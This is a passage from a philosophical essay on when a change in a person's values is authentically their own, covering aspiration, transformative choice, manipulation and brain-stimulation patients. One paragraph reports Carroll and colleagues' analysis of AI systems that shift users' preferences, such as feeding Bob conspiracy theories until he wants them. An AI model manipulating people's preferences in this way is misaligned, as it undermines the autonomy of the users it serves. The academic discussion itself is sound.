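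Suppose Ines's brother-in-law is bored by chamber music but buys a season ticket for her quartet's concerts. He says he would like to talk to Ines about her work, and that there must be something in the music if she has given her life to it. Callard would call his reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value he hasn't yet acquired. Part of the reason, such as his wish to talk to Ines, makes sense to him now. The other part is the value of the music itself, which only the music lover he is trying to become could fully appreciate.

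We can check whether he has the second part. Suppose he learns to talk so convincingly about Schubert that Ines is delighted, but he still hears only scraping. If he feels he has failed, he wanted more than conversation.

In self-cultivation, the person's present values set the standard that her future self has to meet. Callard reverses this. The brother-in-law treats the future music lover as the authority, and judges his own responses by what he can grasp of that man's. His present thoughts and wishes, not his future self, cause him to buy the ticket, but they succeed or fail by the standards of someone he hasn't yet become.

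Other people can still help an aspirant. Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers have transformative effects on people, but typically only if the person being changed participates. Ines can tell her brother-in-law to listen for the viola in the slow movement, but he has to do the listening himself.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard's aspirants never seem to want what they are pursuing. Her music student respects music but takes no pleasure in it, so it is a mystery why she signs up for the class. Callard does say that aspirants partly grasp the new value, but Wolfson thinks her explanation of their reasons omits this partial grasp, leaving only ignorance now and full appreciation later. He argues that the student's behaviour is much less puzzling if she has heard something in music that attracts her.

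Wolfson's description seems closer to how most people acquire a passion. The brother-in-law probably wouldn't last a season unless a few bars had already caught his attention. The description also eases Callard's dilemma, because a value he half sees is neither one he already holds nor one unconnected to him. But some people start with less. A man might go to concerts for a year only because he trusts Ines's judgement, and see no value in the music until the last one. If he ends up loving the music, he still seems to be the author of the change.

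A person can see something as worthwhile and still not be the author of that value, if somebody else installed it. After the bottle-cap operation, Ines finds caps fascinating and learns more about them every week, for reasons that seem excellent to her. The operation started her passion, even though her own reasons explain how it grows.

Someone who gets a little chemical help is harder to judge. Suppose the brother-in-law takes a pill that makes any string quartet sound pleasant for three months, and by the time it wears off he has learned to enjoy the music without it. A child who practises because her mother gives her sweets may come to love music in much the same way. If the brother-in-law knew what the pill would do, he seems to be at least as much the author of his new taste as the child is of hers.

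### Choosing a life one can't imagine

We might also require that people understand what they are getting into, but in 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that they can't in some of life's biggest choices. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could learn in no other way and also changes their deepest preferences.

Paul's main example is having a first child. Ines's cousin Marta has no children, so on Paul's view she can't know what loving her own child would be like. To choose as decision theory recommends, she would have to estimate how good her life would be with and without a child, and she has no basis for the first estimate. Her friends can describe their own lives as parents, but not what hers would be like. Having the child would also change what she cares about, so even a correct estimate might not reflect her preferences when she chooses.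 Paul suggests that people can still choose such an experience rationally if they do it to discover what it is like and who they will become.

One reply is that Marta can estimate how good parenthood would be without knowing what it would be like. Suppose she has watched many people like herself become parents, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that being a parent would be worth 9 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth 2. Its expected value is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, slightly more than the 6 she expects from a life without children. This is a reasonable way to deal with her ignorance, but it doesn't deal with the change in her preferences, since the 9 and the 2 measure how a mother would feel, and Marta isn't one yet.

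Callard replies that people become parents gradually rather than in a single leap. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason explains that people who decide to have children imagine and fantasise about being parents, try to learn about it, and watch other people's children with that in mind. The moment when they say "let's go for it" comes in the middle of a longer process, which can stop and start. If so, Marta doesn't need a complete understanding at the start, because she acquires it along with the new values.

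This is convincing for people who have time to prepare. It works less well for a woman who becomes her orphaned nephew's guardian overnight. She didn't understand what she was taking on, and may not have had much choice. But over the next few years she learns what he needs and comes to put it first, and much of that change is her own doing.

Understanding in advance is neither necessary nor sufficient. The surgeon could show Ines every day of the collector's life, make her appreciate exactly how absorbing bottle caps would be, and then operate while she shouted at him to stop.

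### Approval before and after

Ines does not approve of the bottle-cap operation beforehand. She approves of it afterwards, but only because the operation causes her to. We could therefore require a person to approve of a change both before and after it happens, since approval at only one of these times is clearly not enough.

Carroll and colleagues consider this problem for AI systems that can influence the preferences they are supposed to serve. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system keeps showing them to him, he comes to want them. In another, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. They compare eight standards for judging what a system does, and each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. If we rate each action by Bob's preferences at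 the time, showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, so influencing him scores better overall from the third time onwards. If we use Derek's original preferences, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there. Their most cautious standard permits influence only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as being left alone, under every set of preferences he could come to have. Often, only leaving him alone meets this standard. These counterexamples don't prove that no standard could work. But Carroll and colleagues also point out that influence with the same scores can seem desirable in a different story. If Bob were getting piano lessons that he hated at first, we might be glad that somebody had persisted. So we can't always distinguish education from manipulation by looking at what a person prefers at each stage.

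Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, also starts from AI and argues that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not. She describes three kinds of change. Anna replaces a value when she comes to think that animals matter morally and gives up meat. A second person adds compassion to the courage he already values, and a third refines her idea of honesty so that it also forbids misleading people with true statements. Ammann counts these as real changes only if each person's values could have developed differently, since otherwise they would only be unfolding from a value already there. Applying her categories to the surgeon's work shows that legitimacy doesn't depend on how much of the old self remains. Anna gives up an old value and seems to be the author of the change, whereas the surgeon installed Ines's passion for the union without taking anything away from her.

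Approving of a change both before and after it doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. Suppose the surgeon tells Ines that her practising is damaging her daughter's hearing and that only the bottle-cap operation will make her stop. She is heartbroken but agrees because she thinks it is for the best. Afterwards she is delighted with her new life, and when she finds out that the surgeon lied, she still approves of the operation.

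Requiring her approval to be well informed is not enough. Suppose that a week before the operation, the surgeon secretly made her despise music. She now asks for the bottle caps herself, knowing all the facts. To explain what is wrong, we have to ask how she came to have the attitudes behind her approval.

### A drop a day

Many of these cases involve sudden changes, but a gradual change can have the same problem. Suppose the surgeon puts a drop of something in Ines's tea every morning for ten years. Each drop takes about 15 seconds off the time she wants to spend playing each week, and after some 3,650 drops her 15 hours have fallen to zero. She never differs noticeably from the day before. The change is still the surgeon's doing, and the slowness arguably makes it worse, because she or her husband would have noticed an overnight change and might have had it reversed.

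Scrooge, by contrast, changes in a single night and can say why. Gradual change is usually less worrying because people have time to notice it and resist. If the surgeon told Ines what the drops did and left the bottle with her, she could stop whenever she liked. She might still take one every morning because a single drop makes so little difference, and find one day that she no longer cares about music, much as people lose touch with old friends. She would be at least partly responsible for the change, even though she had never decided to give up music.

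### Patients whose values change under stimulation

Patients with brain stimulators have to decide whether to continue a treatment that may have changed how they make decisions. Pugh and colleagues discuss these patients in terms of authenticity, or living in line with one's true self. Like Watson, they think that to value something is to judge it good. On their account, a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together, and a new value can become part of that self if it comes from a series of changes that made sense to her.

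Pugh and colleagues are responding partly to Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, who think authenticity depends on how a person is now and not on her history. Nyholm and O'Neill consider a patient who has had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for many years. Keeping her obsessions would fit her life story better, but she might be more truly herself without them. Pugh and colleagues reply that people can reject parts of their own past. Some successful academics may value being obsessive about details, while a compulsive hand-washer may be desperate to stop.

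They object to looking only at the present because patients often want to know whether their present values are really their own. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope had complained that telling such a patient that whatever she endorses after careful reflection is authentic doesn't help her, since she may doubt the reflection too. On the historical approach, she can check her reflection by asking how she came to hold a value and whether the steps made sense to her, and by comparing what she thinks with the stimulator on and off.

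Pugh and colleagues distinguish changes in a patient's traits from changes in his values. A 70-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease became hypersexual after surgery and insisted that his partner satisfy him. Once she had, he returned to his normal self and realised that he couldn't control urges he didn't want. His urges were inauthentic, but he could still weigh them against the benefits of treatment by his own standards. Ines is in a similar position with the slot-machine urge. If the man had come to approve of his behaviour, Pugh and colleagues would be more worried, because the treatment would have affected the standards he needed to judge it.

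Pugh and colleagues have the same worry about apathy, another possible effect of stimulation. An apathetic patient may say she wants to continue treatment because she doesn't care what else it does to her. They would give that preference much less weight, especially if she says something different when the stimulator is off. The Dutch patient's doctors took a similar approach when they asked him to choose with his stimulator off.

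Apathy is an awkward example for Pugh and colleagues' theory. If valuing something means judging it good, an apathetic woman could keep all her values, as Ines does after the numbing operation. Pugh and colleagues describe apathy as a failure to be moved to express or act on one's values, which suggests that the values are still there. But their practical advice doesn't depend on whether she keeps her values, because doctors can learn little about them from a choice in which they played no part.

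A change can be a patient's own even if electrical brain stimulation produces it directly. Researchers have tried stimulation as an experimental treatment for anorexia nervosa. A woman might consent to it because she wants to stop wanting to be extremely thin. The stimulation gives her no reasons to change, but she had reasons for choosing it. If it works, the result makes sense to her because she already wanted to change.

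Mr. B. agreed to have electrodes implanted to relieve his obsessive-compulsive disorder, so by the standard of consent he was partly the author of his new calm. He hadn't consented to a passion for Johnny Cash's music. If that passion became his own, it was because he later found that the songs suited him and built part of his life around them.

Pugh and colleagues argue that the value an anorexic patient places on being thin can be authentic, though some clinicians hold that it can't be because it is part of her illness. Over many years, a chronic sufferer may have developed a coherent outlook that includes this value, and she may be able to explain how it fits with everything else she cares about. Even then, it doesn't follow that her doctors should let her starve, since authenticity isn't the only thing that is good for her.

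The hardest case for Pugh and colleagues is a patient who moves between two coherent outlooks, one in which she values thinness above almost everything and one in which she wants to recover. She can't use her values to choose between them, because each outlook comes with its own. Nyholm and O'Neill suggest that if most people recognise only one outlook as reasonable, we have grounds for thinking it is more truly hers. Pugh and colleagues find it odd to discover who someone is by consulting other people's values. They also fear that doctors would overrule patients for the patients' own good while claiming to respect their autonomy.

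In a reply also titled *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (2017), Nyholm and O'Neill agree with Pugh and colleagues that people partly discover and partly create their true selves. If that is right, the patient may not find the answer by examining who she already is, and may have to decide which outlook to build on. Her doctors can point out what she would give up with each.
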